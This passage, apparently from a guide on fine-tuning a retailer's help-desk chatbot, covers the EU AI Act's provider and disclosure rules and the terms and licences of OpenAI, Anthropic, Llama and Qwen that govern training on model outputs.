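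A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider, but then has to describe only the data it used for the modification. Fine-tuning on about 8,000 conversations is very unlikely to make the retailer a provider. The retailer is more affected by the rule that, since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU must tell users they are talking to an AI, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains.

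### Source-model providers' terms

A team also needs permission from the source model's provider to train on the model's output. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models. A help-desk chatbot for one shop is not an obvious competitor, but a general assistant that the retailer sold to other companies might be. If the terms are unclear, the team should ask the provider before generating any data.

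Open models' licences differ in their terms for using model output. Meta's Llama 3 licence forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. Llama 3.1's licence allows this, but anyone who distributes the resulting model has to begin its name with "Llama". Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence has no such condition. A team that downloads a finished dataset should check the source model's terms as well as the dataset's own licence, because whoever published the dataset may not have had the right to permit every use.

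A provider may allow teams to train on its model's outputs but forbid them in its usage policy from generating hateful or sexual text, even text used only to test a filter. Providers can also change their terms, so the dataset record should include a copy of the terms in force on the day the team generated the conversations.
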